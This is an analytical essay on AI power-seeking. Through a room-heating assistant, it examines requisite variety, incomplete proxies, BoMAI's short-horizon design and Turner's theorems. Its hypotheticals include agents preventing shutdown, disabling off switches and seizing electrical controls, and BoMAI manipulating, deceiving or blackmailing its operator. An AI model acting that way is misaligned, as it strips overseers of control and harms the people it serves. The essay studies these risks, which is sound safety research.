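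The first three methods can extend an agent's control somewhat, for example to a generator or a locked door, but they leave the source of the disturbance alone. The electricity company can still cut the power, and the tenants can still go where they like. Removing disturbances at their source is control expansion in the full sense, because the agent has to govern something that would otherwise act independently and that often belongs to somebody else.

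### When controlling the source is cheaper

Suppose a source causes n disturbances a year, and each costs c to answer. Taking control of the source costs S at the start and u a year to maintain. Over T years, removal is cheaper than responding if:

S + uT < ncT

Suppose an assistant loses 1 unit to each of ten power cuts a year, and taking over the electrical controls uses 50 units, plus 2 a year to keep them. The takeover then saves 8 units a year and breaks even after six and a quarter years. It makes no sense for an assistant that has to heat the room only until this evening. It might for one with no end date, unless the yearly upkeep reaches 10 units, when the takeover would never break even. Frequent disturbances and long-lasting goals therefore favor taking control of the source of the disturbances, while high upkeep counts against it.

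Maintenance could take a lot of work because controlling a source of disturbances can create new ones. In *Special Operations Forces*, Norman and Bar-Yam (2016) apply the law to military intervention and compare small specialized units to an immune system. They argue for dealing with threats while they are small, since large interventions disrupt healthy parts of a society and create openings for new threats, as when the invasion of Iraq gave terrorist networks the chance to grow. Similarly, if the assistant locks the windows, tenants may force them open, bring in fans or complain to the manager, and the assistant would then have to deal with these new disturbances.

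An agent with flexible responses has another reason to leave the source of disturbances alone. If tenants cause 32 of the 64 disturbances, shutting them all out of the building lowers H(D) from 6 bits to 5. Adding one on-off control can gain the same bit by doubling the number of responses, provided it combines freely with the existing settings to produce useful new effects. For an agent with many such controls, removing half of all disturbances is a lot of work to gain one bit. But if each response needs its own machine, removing 32 disturbances could save 32 machines.

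An agent has the strongest reason to stop a disturbance at its source when the disturbance would take away its ability to respond. If someone switches the assistant off, it can't correct the temperature afterwards, so it has to prepare beforehand, perhaps by leaving the radiator on a simple thermostat that works without it. That buffer would take little effort to set up and would give the assistant no control over anyone. But if the job needs the assistant's continued attention, such a buffer won't be enough, and preventing the shutdown becomes more valuable to the assistant.

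### What another variable adds

So far the goal has covered only one variable. The case for blaming goal scope is that each added variable can expose the goal to new disturbances. If the manager also wants the humidity held at 50 percent, wet coats and boiling kettles matter. If the assistant also has to keep the electricity bill below a fixed sum, tariffs and fuel prices matter too.

The size of the effect depends on whether the new disturbances are independent of the old ones. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam discuss two rooms, each with its own thermostat. The thermostats must be able to act independently if the rooms' heating needs vary independently, and their states must be correlated if the needs are correlated. With 64 possible disturbances each, as above, two independent rooms face 64 × 64 = 4,096 combinations, or 12 bits. If the same weather affects both rooms identically, there are still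 only 64 combinations, or 6 bits.

Widening a goal's scope can easily add more bits to the required response than tightening its precision. If the manager accepts any of 8 neighboring temperatures, one room requires 3 bits of response, and ten independent rooms with the same tolerance require 30. For a single room to require 30 bits, its tolerance would have to be halved 27 times, from 0.8 degrees to about six billionths of a degree, and there would have to be at least 2^30 (about a billion) distinct disturbances. With only 64 disturbances, one room can't require more than 6 bits, however strict the manager is.

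That ceiling isn't quite fixed, since a stricter tolerance can turn events that could otherwise be ignored into disturbances. A person breathing near the thermometer matters if the tolerance is a thousandth of a degree, but not if it is half a degree. Still, I think this is a good argument that wider goals usually require more capacity, and a stronger one than counting the things a goal mentions.

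Counting the bits of response a controller needs gives a weaker argument about control expansion, because the total doesn't show whether the missing responses lie inside or outside the goal. If the controller needs 30 bits, ten radiators with 8 settings each already supply them, while a single room exposed to power cuts may need only one more response, a generator.

### What the law cannot settle

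The number of disturbances depends on how one counts them. There are far more than 64 possible weather patterns, but they may have only eight different effects on the thermometer. Principia Cybernetica Web argues that the variety of possible perturbations is unlimited, so a system should always try to maximize its own variety. This resembles Yudkowsky's broomstick example, in which there is always another doubt to remove. But the advice doesn't account for the resources needed to acquire more responses, and the bacterium described on the same page survives with two.

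The scale of the responses matters as well as their number. An assistant might have thousands of fine valve settings, more than enough to match 64 disturbances in number, and still be unable to replace a dead boiler. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam give the example of an army of ants, which may have more fine-grained complexity than its environment but can move a large object only if the ants coordinate. Their version of the law therefore requires a system to have at least as much complexity as its environment at every scale. Meeting this requirement is necessary for control but doesn't guarantee it, because a system that can respond differently to every disturbance may still choose the wrong responses.

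Low entropy doesn't guarantee the right temperature. Girolami and colleagues note that measuring control by how much it reduces entropy doesn't distinguish one perfectly definite state from another. A room that stays at exactly 5 degrees all winter varies as little in temperature as one that stays at exactly 20.

The biggest gap is between what an agent would need to hold a variable steady and what it will do. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) treat requisite variety as only one of four requirements for control, along with the ability to set goals, subsystems whose goals are sufficiently aligned with the main one, and a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Even when discussing variety, they ask whether the decision-making will use all the power available to it.

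An agent with too few responses can simply fail. For example, an ordinary thermostat lets the room get cold when the power goes out. The assistant might buy a generator, ask the manager for help, or accept a cold room and report it. The inequality is the same in all three cases.

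## How the limits written into a goal restrict an agent's reach

The limits the manager wrote into the single-room assistant's goal partly determine how it responds to a power cut. If the scope of an AI's goal drives it to extend its control, a manager who writes tight enough limits has little to fear even from a strong optimizer.

Under Arbital's definition, a goal is a task only if bounded space, time and effort are enough to satisfy it completely. "Make as many paperclips as possible" fails on all three, because paperclips anywhere and at any time add to the score, and more effort produces more of them. "Keep this room at 20 degrees until six this evening" passes on space and time, but it passes on effort only if the agent doesn't face a series of plans that each take more effort and rank higher than the last. The broomstick's cauldron goal had a deadline but still failed on effort.

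### What each limit removes

Limiting a goal to one place removes an agent's reason to repeat the work elsewhere. An assistant that has to heat every room in the city benefits from controlling each additional boiler. If it has only one room to heat, a boiler across the street matters only if it affects that room. The power station is also outside the limit, but it affects the room, so the assistant still has a reason to protect its electricity supply.

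A time limit reduces the number of disturbances the agent will face. Suppose power cuts happen at random, on average once every 1,000 days, and a single cut makes the assistant fail.

| Length of the goal | Chance of at least one power cut |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.1% |
| 10 days | 1% |
| 1 year | 31% |
| 10 years | 97% |

If a generator costs the assistant 1 percent of the value of success, it becomes worth buying when the goal lasts about ten days. Even a maximizer wouldn't buy it for a one-day goal, because it could add at most 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success. Over ten years, it could add up to 97 percentage points. The agent optimizes equally hard in every row, so the difference comes entirely from the goal's duration. This result depends on the generator costing the agent something, since a maximizer would accept a free one even for a goal lasting an afternoon.

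Deadlines also rule out slow investments. In the example in section 3, taking over the electrical controls paid off only after six and a quarter years, so an agent whose goal ends tonight would gain nothing from it.

A limit on effort gives the agent a reason to stop while it still has resources that could make success more likely. In Arbital's example, a broomstick that has to fill a cauldron by a deadline may accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. This changes how hard the broomstick optimizes, but not the task or the deadline.

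Ngo and colleagues argue that scope matters because power is more useful to an agent with a large-scale goal. Money, new technology and self-improvement serve many purposes but often take a long time to produce benefits, so they help such an agent more. Thorstad questions the broader argument that agents with a wide variety of goals will seek power, but the comparison between large and small goals depends only on the weaker claim that a smaller goal gives an agent less reason to seek it.

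A goal about a single question can still lead an AI to acquire vast resources if it sets no deadline and no limit on effort. Bostrom's example is an AI that has to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, and turns the Solar System into computing hardware to do it. Without those limits, the goal isn't a task in Arbital's sense. How far the AI would go also depends on what it learned in training. Suppose its trainers rewarded it for solving math problems and never gave it a chance to acquire more computers. It might have learned the goal of solving problems by thinking about them, or the goal of solving them by any available means. It would behave the same way in training in both cases, but only the second goal gives it a reason to take over the Solar System.

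A limited goal may also make it easier to withhold powers from an AI. Yudkowsky points out in *Limited AGI* that an AI with tasks of limited scope may need only limited material and cognitive powers. The manager of a single room can therefore refuse to give an AI assistant the password to the electrical controls. Limiting what the assistant can think about is harder. A general AI doesn't have one module for thinking about cars and another for planes, so designers can't simply make one weaker. Yudkowsky also expects an AI to find reasons to increase its powers in many different places, and designers would have to prevent this in each one.

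### When a goal leaves too much out

A manager can also narrow a goal by mentioning fewer things, but this can make the agent reach further. The remark Soares quoted describes this danger, in which a system sets the variables missing from its objective to extreme values. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, compared the result to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

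An agent has no reason to change a variable unrelated to its score, but it pushes a variable to an extreme when doing so frees up something that raises the score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this mathematically.

In one model, the state of the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so increasing one eventually means reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy, a stated score that rises with J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The robot changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states, and eventually raises the proxy as high as possible.

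Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above that value, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. This would increase the proxy, so the state wouldn't be final.

For example, suppose the assistant has 100 units of money to divide between heating and repairs, and the manager's utility is the square root of the heating money plus the square root of the repair money. The proxy counts only heating. Each unit of debt in the repair budget lowers the manager's utility by 1.

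| Heating (the proxy) | Repairs | Manager's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 150 | −50 | −37.8 |

At first the assistant helps the manager, because the building was spending too little on heating. Past 50 units, every increase in the proxy makes the manager worse off. The assistant takes over the repair budget because its goal doesn't mention repairs. If the goal valued heating and repairs as the manager does, the assistant would stop at 50 units each. Controlling the repair budget would then no longer count as control expansion, since repairs would be part of the goal, but in practice what would change is that the building would still have money for repairs.

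The size of the loss depends on how low the repair budget can go. If it can't go below zero, the manager ends up with a utility of 10, but if the assistant can borrow without limit, the manager's utility has no lower bound. The paper's main theorem gives the general condition for losses of this kind. For every level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level must form a compact set, which here means a closed and bounded one. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. When this condition holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to any given level, provided the minimum of a missing attribute is low enough. When it doesn't hold, some incomplete proxies avoid this result.

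Adding attributes to a goal protects those attributes but not the ones it still omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but their proxy includes only two of these. Whichever two they choose, total utility eventually falls below where it started.

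The theorem is a weaker argument against small tasks than it may seem, because it requires a proxy that always rises with the attributes it counts, as "spend as much as possible on heating" does. If the goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees, the theorem doesn't apply to the temperature itself, since more heat is no improvement once the room reaches 20. It could still apply to the resources that protect the temperature if the assistant is a maximizer and each extra unit of money makes success a little more likely. The assistant would then have the same reason to drain the repair budget as the broomstick has to pour another bucket.

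The model also assumes strong optimization, since the robot continues until it can't raise the proxy any further. In the table, an assistant with the same incomplete goal would help the manager if it stopped at 50 units. Because the goal leaves out repairs, the assistant takes its extra resources from them, and it takes more the harder it optimizes.

One remedy is to require the robot to leave every missing attribute unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any gain in the proxy is then also a gain in the person's utility, if the two otherwise agree. But the gain may be zero. If the repair budget has to stay at 80 and there is no spare money, heating stays at 20. They also note that it would be difficult to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

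Another remedy is to give the robot a short-lived goal and revise it at regular intervals. At the start, an extra unit of heating is worth about 0.11 to the manager and an extra unit of repairs about 0.06. So the manager can ask for more heating, check the budget often and stop the assistant when heating and repairs each have 50 units, where the two values are equal. The paper proves that this approach can guarantee improvement, but only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks, and doesn't interfere with the person's ability to change its goal.

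### A maximizer with a very short horizon

A more radical approach is to build the time limit into what the agent maximizes. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) does this for a reinforcement learning agent, which learns to choose actions that maximize its expected reward. If such an agent could take over the world, it could give itself the maximum reward for the rest of its existence. The paper's design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), is meant to remove the benefit of a takeover.

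BoMAI runs in episodes with a fixed maximum number of steps, and it maximizes only the reward for the current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. Its only actions are to display short texts on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door opens.

BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room. By then it has received all its reward for the episode, which is all it maximizes, so a plan to gain power outside the room can't increase that reward. This would hold even if BoMAI knew exactly how to take over the world.

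BoMAI is the best theoretical example of limited scope restraining a strong optimizer. It has no threshold at which it stops looking for better actions, and Cohen and colleagues expect it to earn far more reward than a human could. Only its short horizon and the room can keep it from seeking power outside.

The argument so far assumes that BoMAI understands its situation correctly, but BoMAI has to learn how the world works. It might come to believe that its reward is whatever number a memory cell in the computer contains, and that someone could change that number after the door opens. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside that tampers with the cell. This belief could fit all of BoMAI's experience if nobody had ever tampered with the memory.

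Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI favor models of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that also tracks events outside the room should need more memory. They call a model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode caused. They prove that as the penalty on memory increases, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. They also prove that in the long run BoMAI earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who chooses its actions in some of the episodes.

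The safety proof rests on three assumptions:

- The true description of the world is among the models BoMAI considers.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one.
- Nobody tampers with the computer.

The first assumption makes BoMAI impossible to build as described, because the agent would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives. For the second assumption, Cohen and colleagues offer indirect evidence from OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for learning agents. Among agents that scored above the median, memory use increased with the size of the environment. This fits the assumption but doesn't directly test models of the outside world.

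The proof also covers only what happens eventually, without establishing when. Cohen and colleagues make a plausible but informal argument that BoMAI would be safe earlier, because it would learn that opening the door ends its rewards well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

### What can still happen inside the room

BoMAI has no incentive to affect the outside world, but it does have one to influence the operator, who controls its reward. In a comment on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the forum post where Cohen presented the design, Wei Dai suggested that BoMAI would manipulate the operator's mind to get the maximum reward if it could. Dai also imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks BoMAI whether to seek emergency treatment. If the correct answer is yes, BoMAI has a reason to say no, because the operator's going to the hospital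 would end the episode.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on the same design, gives the rule behind this incentive. BoMAI receives a reward of 0 for every step that remains in the episode when someone presses the button. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and BoMAI expects an average reward of 0.9 per step. If the operator leaves after 40 steps, BoMAI loses an expected 54 units of reward. The rule makes the outside world irrelevant to BoMAI, but it also means that BoMAI loses reward when the operator leaves early.

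Cohen conceded part of the point, replying that BoMAI can perform only tasks that an operator can convert into a reward without leaving the room. An operator can reward an answer that sounds plausible but can't always tell whether it is true.

### What outlasts a deadline

An agent whose goal has a deadline has no reason to care what happens afterwards, including any harm it causes. Arbital notes that a broomstick with a 1 pm deadline could fill the cauldron and destroy the world after 1 pm, because nothing in its goal forbids it. The broomstick would gain nothing from destroying the world, so the destruction would have to be a side effect of how it filled the cauldron.

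BoMAI's answers can have delayed effects too, since the operator remembers them after leaving. Cohen and colleagues discuss whether it might blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. They think this is unlikely to be very dangerous, because the operator can prevent the damage by doing nothing in the outside world. Doing nothing works against an open threat but offers less protection against advice that looks harmless, because people ask an AI for advice in order to act on it.

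The room assistant has a deadline of six o'clock but no sealed room, so at nine in the morning it can still take over the electrical controls if that will help before six. The deadline rules out only steps that would help too late, while BoMAI's room ensures that no step outside it can help in time. A short horizon therefore protects the rest of the building only if the agent can't reach and benefit from it before time runs out.

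Some of the assistant's actions may also have effects after six. For example, it might write a small program to protect the thermostat settings. It gains nothing by making the program stop at six, so unless its instructions require this, the program may keep overriding the manager's changes all night. A maximizer that isn't quite certain its clock is right also has a tiny reason to keep heating the room at five past six.

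### Limits on ends and limits on means

The room, the target temperature and the deadline define which outcomes count as success, but they don't restrict how the assistant may bring those outcomes about. An instruction such as "use only the radiator" does restrict the assistant's methods.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* makes a similar distinction. A consequentialist objective scores outcomes regardless of how the agent produced them, so a room at 20 degrees scores the same whether the assistant used the radiator or seized the building's electrical controls. A deontological objective scores the actions themselves, as when developers train an AI to imitate what people do. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed consequentialist objective leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. To avoid this through the objective alone, the designer would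 have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. But a consequentialist objective would also let a designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer reward an AI for curing it.

Limits on means can be incomplete in the same way as limits on ends. If the manager forbids the assistant to touch the electrical controls, it may persuade an electrician to do it. A list of forbidden actions has to cover every route to the power supply, just as a list of valued attributes has to include everything the manager cares about. A list of permitted actions can be much shorter, since "use only the radiator" rules out the generator, the electrician and the locked windows without mentioning them.

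How the manager enforces the limit also matters. If breaking the rule only lowers the assistant's score, a maximizer will break it whenever the expected gain is larger than the penalty. If the assistant has no password, email account or money, it has far fewer ways to break the rule, much as BoMAI can do nothing except print text. But an assistant that controls only a radiator can't keep the room warm during a power cut.

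## Whether power-seeking depends on optimizing hard at all

An assistant that controls a radiator can bring about many more outcomes if it also has the password to the electrical controls. The AI researcher Alexander Turner and several co-authors have proved theorems showing that, in certain environments, most possible goals favor positions from which an agent can reach more outcomes. The goals can be narrow, and the later theorems also cover agents that don't optimize hard.

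### A cherry, an apple and a banana

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* is about agents that pursue their goals perfectly. It models the world as a finite set of states. The agent's actions move it from one state to another, and a reward function assigns each state a number. Turner and his co-authors fixed the environment and asked which actions are optimal for most ways of rearranging the same rewards among the states.

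In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost ends up in a "game over" state and stays there. A player who avoids the ghost can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Any of these might have the highest reward, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghost. The paper treats an AI's shutdown the same way, as a state the agent can't leave. If the agent maximizes its average reward over unlimited time, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, even if they don't mention survival.

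Turner later illustrated the idea with a robot choosing a piece of fruit. A cherry is in front of the robot, and an apple and a banana are in a locked cupboard. Opening the cupboard represents gaining power. The robot's utilities for the three fruits are 10, 5 and 0 in some order, so there are six possible goals. The table gives the chance that different agents open the cupboard. Each of the first three rows covers two of the six goals.

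| Utility of the cherry | Maximizer | Satisficer | Boltzmann-rational agent | Random chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 50% | 0.7% | 67% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% | 99.3% | 67% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Average | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The satisficer picks at random among the fruits with a utility of at least 3. The Boltzmann-rational agent follows the Boltzmann formula from section 1, with an optimizing power of 1 and equal initial probabilities. All four agents open the cupboard two times in three on average. They respond only to the utilities, not the names of the fruits, so each fruit has a one-in-three chance of being chosen over the six goals, and two of the three are in the cupboard.

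Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved a general version of this result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. It covers any agent whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options. This includes all the agents in the table, as well as agents that minimize utility, agents that draw k options at random and keep the best, and quantilizers whose base distribution makes every option equally likely.

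Several of these agents can be adjusted to optimize more or less strongly. An agent that draws k options chooses at random when k is 1 and behaves almost like a maximizer when k is very large. Changing a Boltzmann-rational agent's optimizing power or a quantilizer's fraction q has a similar effect. In the fruit example, none of these adjustments changes the average of two in three. Turner concluded that aligning such agents with what people want is hard because it is so easy to give them a wrong goal, "not because agents will maximize too hard".

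The averages don't show how the two agents differ on individual goals. The maximizer favors the cupboard under four of the six goals and the cherry under two. The satisficer favors the cupboard under only two and is equally likely to choose either under the other four. Turner and Tadepalli claim in the caption to their version of the example that two-thirds of the goals strictly favor the larger set for every agent shown, which is therefore wrong for the satisficer. Their theorem still holds, because no goal makes the satisficer favor the cherry.

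### Orbits, copies and retargetability

A goal's orbit is the set of all its relabelings, meaning the goals that assign the same utilities to the outcomes in any order. The orbit of the robot's goal contains six goals. An agent is retargetable from the cherry to the cupboard if some fixed relabeling turns every goal under which it favors the cherry into one under which it favors the cupboard. Swapping the utilities of the cherry and the apple does this for the maximizer, and so does swapping those of the cherry and the banana. The maximizer favors the cherry under two goals, and the two swaps turn these into four different goals under which it opens the cupboard.

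The general proof works in the same way. Suppose n relabelings each redirect the agent from a set of outcomes A to a set B, and they never produce the same goal twice. Then in every orbit:

number of goals favoring B ≥ n × number of goals favoring A

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem confirms a conjecture that the tendency to seek power grows with the number of options. If turning right offers 500 times as many options as turning left, in the sense their theorem requires, then right is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions as left is. The original theorem for optimal policies guaranteed only that right is better for at least as many reward functions as left is. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem doesn't apply to a robot that takes the cherry whatever its goal, because reassigning rewards among the outcomes doesn't change what it does.

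B has to contain n copies of A, not just more options than A. This means there are n ways to swap outcomes that each turn A into part of B without disturbing the other copies. The swaps must also leave the agent's full set of options unchanged. In this sense, the cupboard contains two copies of the cherry, one from swapping it with the apple and one from swapping it with the banana.

Turner gave a counterexample showing that counting options is not enough. Suppose the cupboard offers two lotteries instead of two fruits. One gives an apple with a probability of 30 percent and a banana with 70 percent, and the other reverses these odds. The cupboard still has two options against one, but relabeling the fruits cannot turn a guaranteed cherry into a lottery. If the three fruits are worth 10, 8 and 0 in some order, a maximizer takes the cherry under four of the six possible goals. When the cherry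 is worth 8, for example, the better lottery is worth at most 0.7 × 10 = 7.

### Options that a weak agent never finds

The random chooser in the table picks a fruit at random and then gets it, even if that means opening a lock. A robot that moved its arm at random would rarely get into the cupboard. Turner and Tadepalli compare the two to driving to a random destination and turning a steering wheel at random. If only one of five available actions saves an agent's life, an agent that picks its actions at random will usually die, however many outcomes it could have reached by surviving.

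Turner and Tadepalli's main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. The player can reach far more screens by leaving the first room than by staying in it. An agent that can reach any of these screens, and maximizes a reward based on the last one it sees, will therefore leave the room under most reward functions. But DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to find its way out. Changing the rewards for keys and swords can't retarget it to the other rooms, because it never discovers what is there. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much better, and they expect it to be much more retargetable. They speculate that better algorithms are more retargetable in general.

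The amount of search therefore matters even if the rule for choosing between known options doesn't. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* describes an environment with an enormous number of actions. Going left leads to two final states that are easy to reach. Going right leads to three, but two of them can each be reached only by one particular action out of 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. An ideal agent has more power on the right, but an agent that learns by trial and error has more on the left. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the agent's power at the start is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it knows how to reach the three easy states, and 5/6 if it can reach all five.

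A room assistant that considers ten ordinary heating plans may never consider the electrical controls, whatever its goal is. If it searches through a million plans, it may find several that use them. Turner and Tadepalli made a similar point in 2022, when they wrote that training agents to complete tasks wasn't yet dangerous because the agents couldn't learn action sequences complex enough to keep them active against their designers' wishes.

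Optimization strength also affects how much a well-chosen goal helps. When the cherry is worth 10, the maximizer never opens the cupboard, but the satisficer opens it half the time and the random chooser two-thirds of the time. A designer who can give the robot exactly this goal should prefer the maximizer. If the designer is likely to get the goal wrong, the maximizer loses this advantage, and over all six goals it does no better than the others.

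The result for quantilizers depends on every option being equally likely in the base distribution. If the base distribution instead gives taking the cherry a 98 percent probability, an agent that only samples from it opens the cupboard 2 percent of the time. A distribution based on human behavior might well be this uneven, though Turner warns that the plans it includes for doing anything interesting would also have to be safe.

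### The goals that people would write

The theorems require a set of goals that contains every relabeling of its members, or at least enough relabelings for the counting argument to hold. But people usually write goals about a few variables, and most relabelings of such a goal are nothing like it.

Suppose a room can be at 18, 20 or 22 degrees with its lights on or off, which makes six states. The lights start off. The assistant can set the temperature with the radiator, but it needs the electrical controls to switch on the lights. The goal "20 degrees" gives a utility of 1 to the two states at 20 degrees and 0 to the other four. Its orbit contains 15 goals, one for every pair of states. Three of these pairs have the lights on in both states, so one goal in five requires the electrical controls.

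Most of the 15 goals are strange, such as "18 degrees with the lights on or 22 degrees with them off". Only three are about temperature alone, and none of those requires the controls. Goal scope matters here because access to the lights doesn't let the assistant reach any new temperatures. The exception, as before, is a power cut, when the controls do affect the temperature.

A route to more power can also be slower. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives another example, in which one route leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with 2/3. The more powerful position can reach three final states, while the other can reach two of those three more quickly. If the rewards are random, the route to greater power is optimal only one time in three. For most goals it only adds delay, as fetching the password would for an assistant that needs only the radiator.

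The theorems count how many goals favor power, but they don't measure how much power an agent will seek for any one of them. A goal that requires a password for five minutes counts as much as one that requires control of the city's electricity. A defender could address this by applying the theorems to larger sets of outcomes, but the result would depend heavily on relabeling. Suppose the assistant can reach one outcome with the radiator, two more with the building's controls and another 97 only with the city's grid. If all 100 have different utilities, the best outcome requires the grid in 97 percent of the relabelings. But those 97 outcomes may differ only in what happens across town, and an assistant whose goal concerns one room may value them all equally.

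Turner and Tadepalli list several cases in which their results don't apply or aren't worrying. The AI may share its designers' interests, it may not be retargetable, or it may be retargetable only over its immediate actions and not over final outcomes. They also say they don't know how to apply their theorem to environments with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe, and a building is roughly such an environment. They claim that training with different rewards would give advanced agents different internal goals, but they call this speculation.

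### From useful to catastrophic

Even if power would help with most of the goals people write, an agent may not pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that writers often treat as one:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
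- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it because, unlike Yudkowsky's broomstick, he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So Goal Realization doesn't imply Goal Pursuit for an agent with several goals. Goal Pursuit doesn't imply Catastrophic Goal Pursuit either, since many people pursue some money, but far fewer would rob a bank for it and almost nobody tries to rule the world.

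Even Goal Realization may need more explanation. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's thesis requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and gives reasons to doubt that existing accounts support the thesis in its dangerous form. If anything that makes success more likely promotes a goal, then a generator promotes the goal of a warm room, but so do thousands of other small precautions, and the fact that they all help doesn't show that the assistant will take them.

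The step from Goal Pursuit to catastrophe matters less for the room assistant, which can expand its control without causing a catastrophe. The bank example is more relevant because an assistant that values its manager's rules might refuse to take the controls even if taking them would help.

Thorstad first objects that the original theorem supports a different conclusion from the one its defenders need. If an AI is already trying to disempower humanity, a tendency to avoid shutdown would make it harder to stop, but that tendency doesn't show that the AI would try to disempower humanity. An AI that seeks power in the theorem's sense might also use that power to save the whales. Turner and his co-authors conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad points out that they offer little argument for this.

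This objection is strong against the claim about catastrophe but weaker against a claim that the AI will extend its control. An assistant that disables its own off switch has taken control of something its goal doesn't mention, even if it then only heats the room.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a rational agent would do if its desires were random. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance. Turner's lotteries help explain this, because a lottery's utility is the average of its prizes' utilities, which makes it less likely to be the best of several options. Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

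According to Thorstad, Gallow agrees that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but doubts that this would lead them to disempower people, because that would leave fewer agents to interact with and could close off options. An agent biased towards keeping its options open also need not make them as secure as possible. For example, an assistant might avoid cutting off its own electricity but not buy a generator in case somebody else cuts it off. Gallow concludes that showing that AI agents will seek power in a worrying sense requires more assumptions about what they are like and what they want.

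### Are most goals likely goals?

Thorstad also objects to the counting itself. Suppose designers replace an AI's single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the AI can move between freely but never leave. If staying active offers two final outcomes and shutdown offers one, two-thirds of the goals that assign each outcome a different utility favor staying active. If Dreamland replaces the shutdown outcome with 98 outcomes, 98 percent of such goals favor entering Dreamland.

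Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. If most AIs would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated AI would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, we can infer little about what it will do from the number of states, and the original argument about shutdown is no longer convincing either. A defender can reply that the outcomes available to an active AI differ in ways that matter to realistic goals, while those in Dreamland don't. That seems right, but the argument then depends on a judgment about which goals are realistic rather than on a count of all goals.

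Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has, not on versions of that goal with the values swapped among outcomes. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street (which he values at 1), robbing her (−100), blackmailing her (−150) and murdering her (−500). Of the 24 ways to assign these values to the four outcomes, 18 make one of the crimes the best choice. This doesn't mean that Thorstad was lucky to end up with decent values, or that inventing more crimes would make him more likely to commit one. His upbringing didn't select his values at random, and he thinks a superintelligent AI with reasonably good training could also learn reliably that disempowering humanity is wrong.

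To show that language models understand such things, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, a danger Russell had described. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a model can recognize a terrible plan when somebody describes it, but it is weak evidence about what an agent will do partway through a long task, when nobody has pointed out what is wrong with its plan.

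*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* anticipates part of this objection. It acknowledges that some relabelings are more likely than others, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but adds that they may still find it hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. On this view, the count matters because designers may miss the intended goal. If more of the alternatives favor power than not, such a mistake will probably be dangerous.

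How much this matters depends on how often training goes wrong. Suppose training produces the intended goal, which doesn't favor power, 99 percent of the time, and otherwise produces a random relabeling of it. With two powerful outcomes for each ordinary one, as in the fruit example, about 0.67 percent of the resulting maximizers seek power. With 500, just under 1 percent do. Halving the rate of training errors would then reduce the risk more than cutting the number of powerful outcomes from 500 to two. The theorems don't provide an estimate of that error rate. If training errors aren't random relabelings, the proportion of errors that produce goals favoring power could also be much higher or lower.

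## Satisficing, effort limits and bounded search

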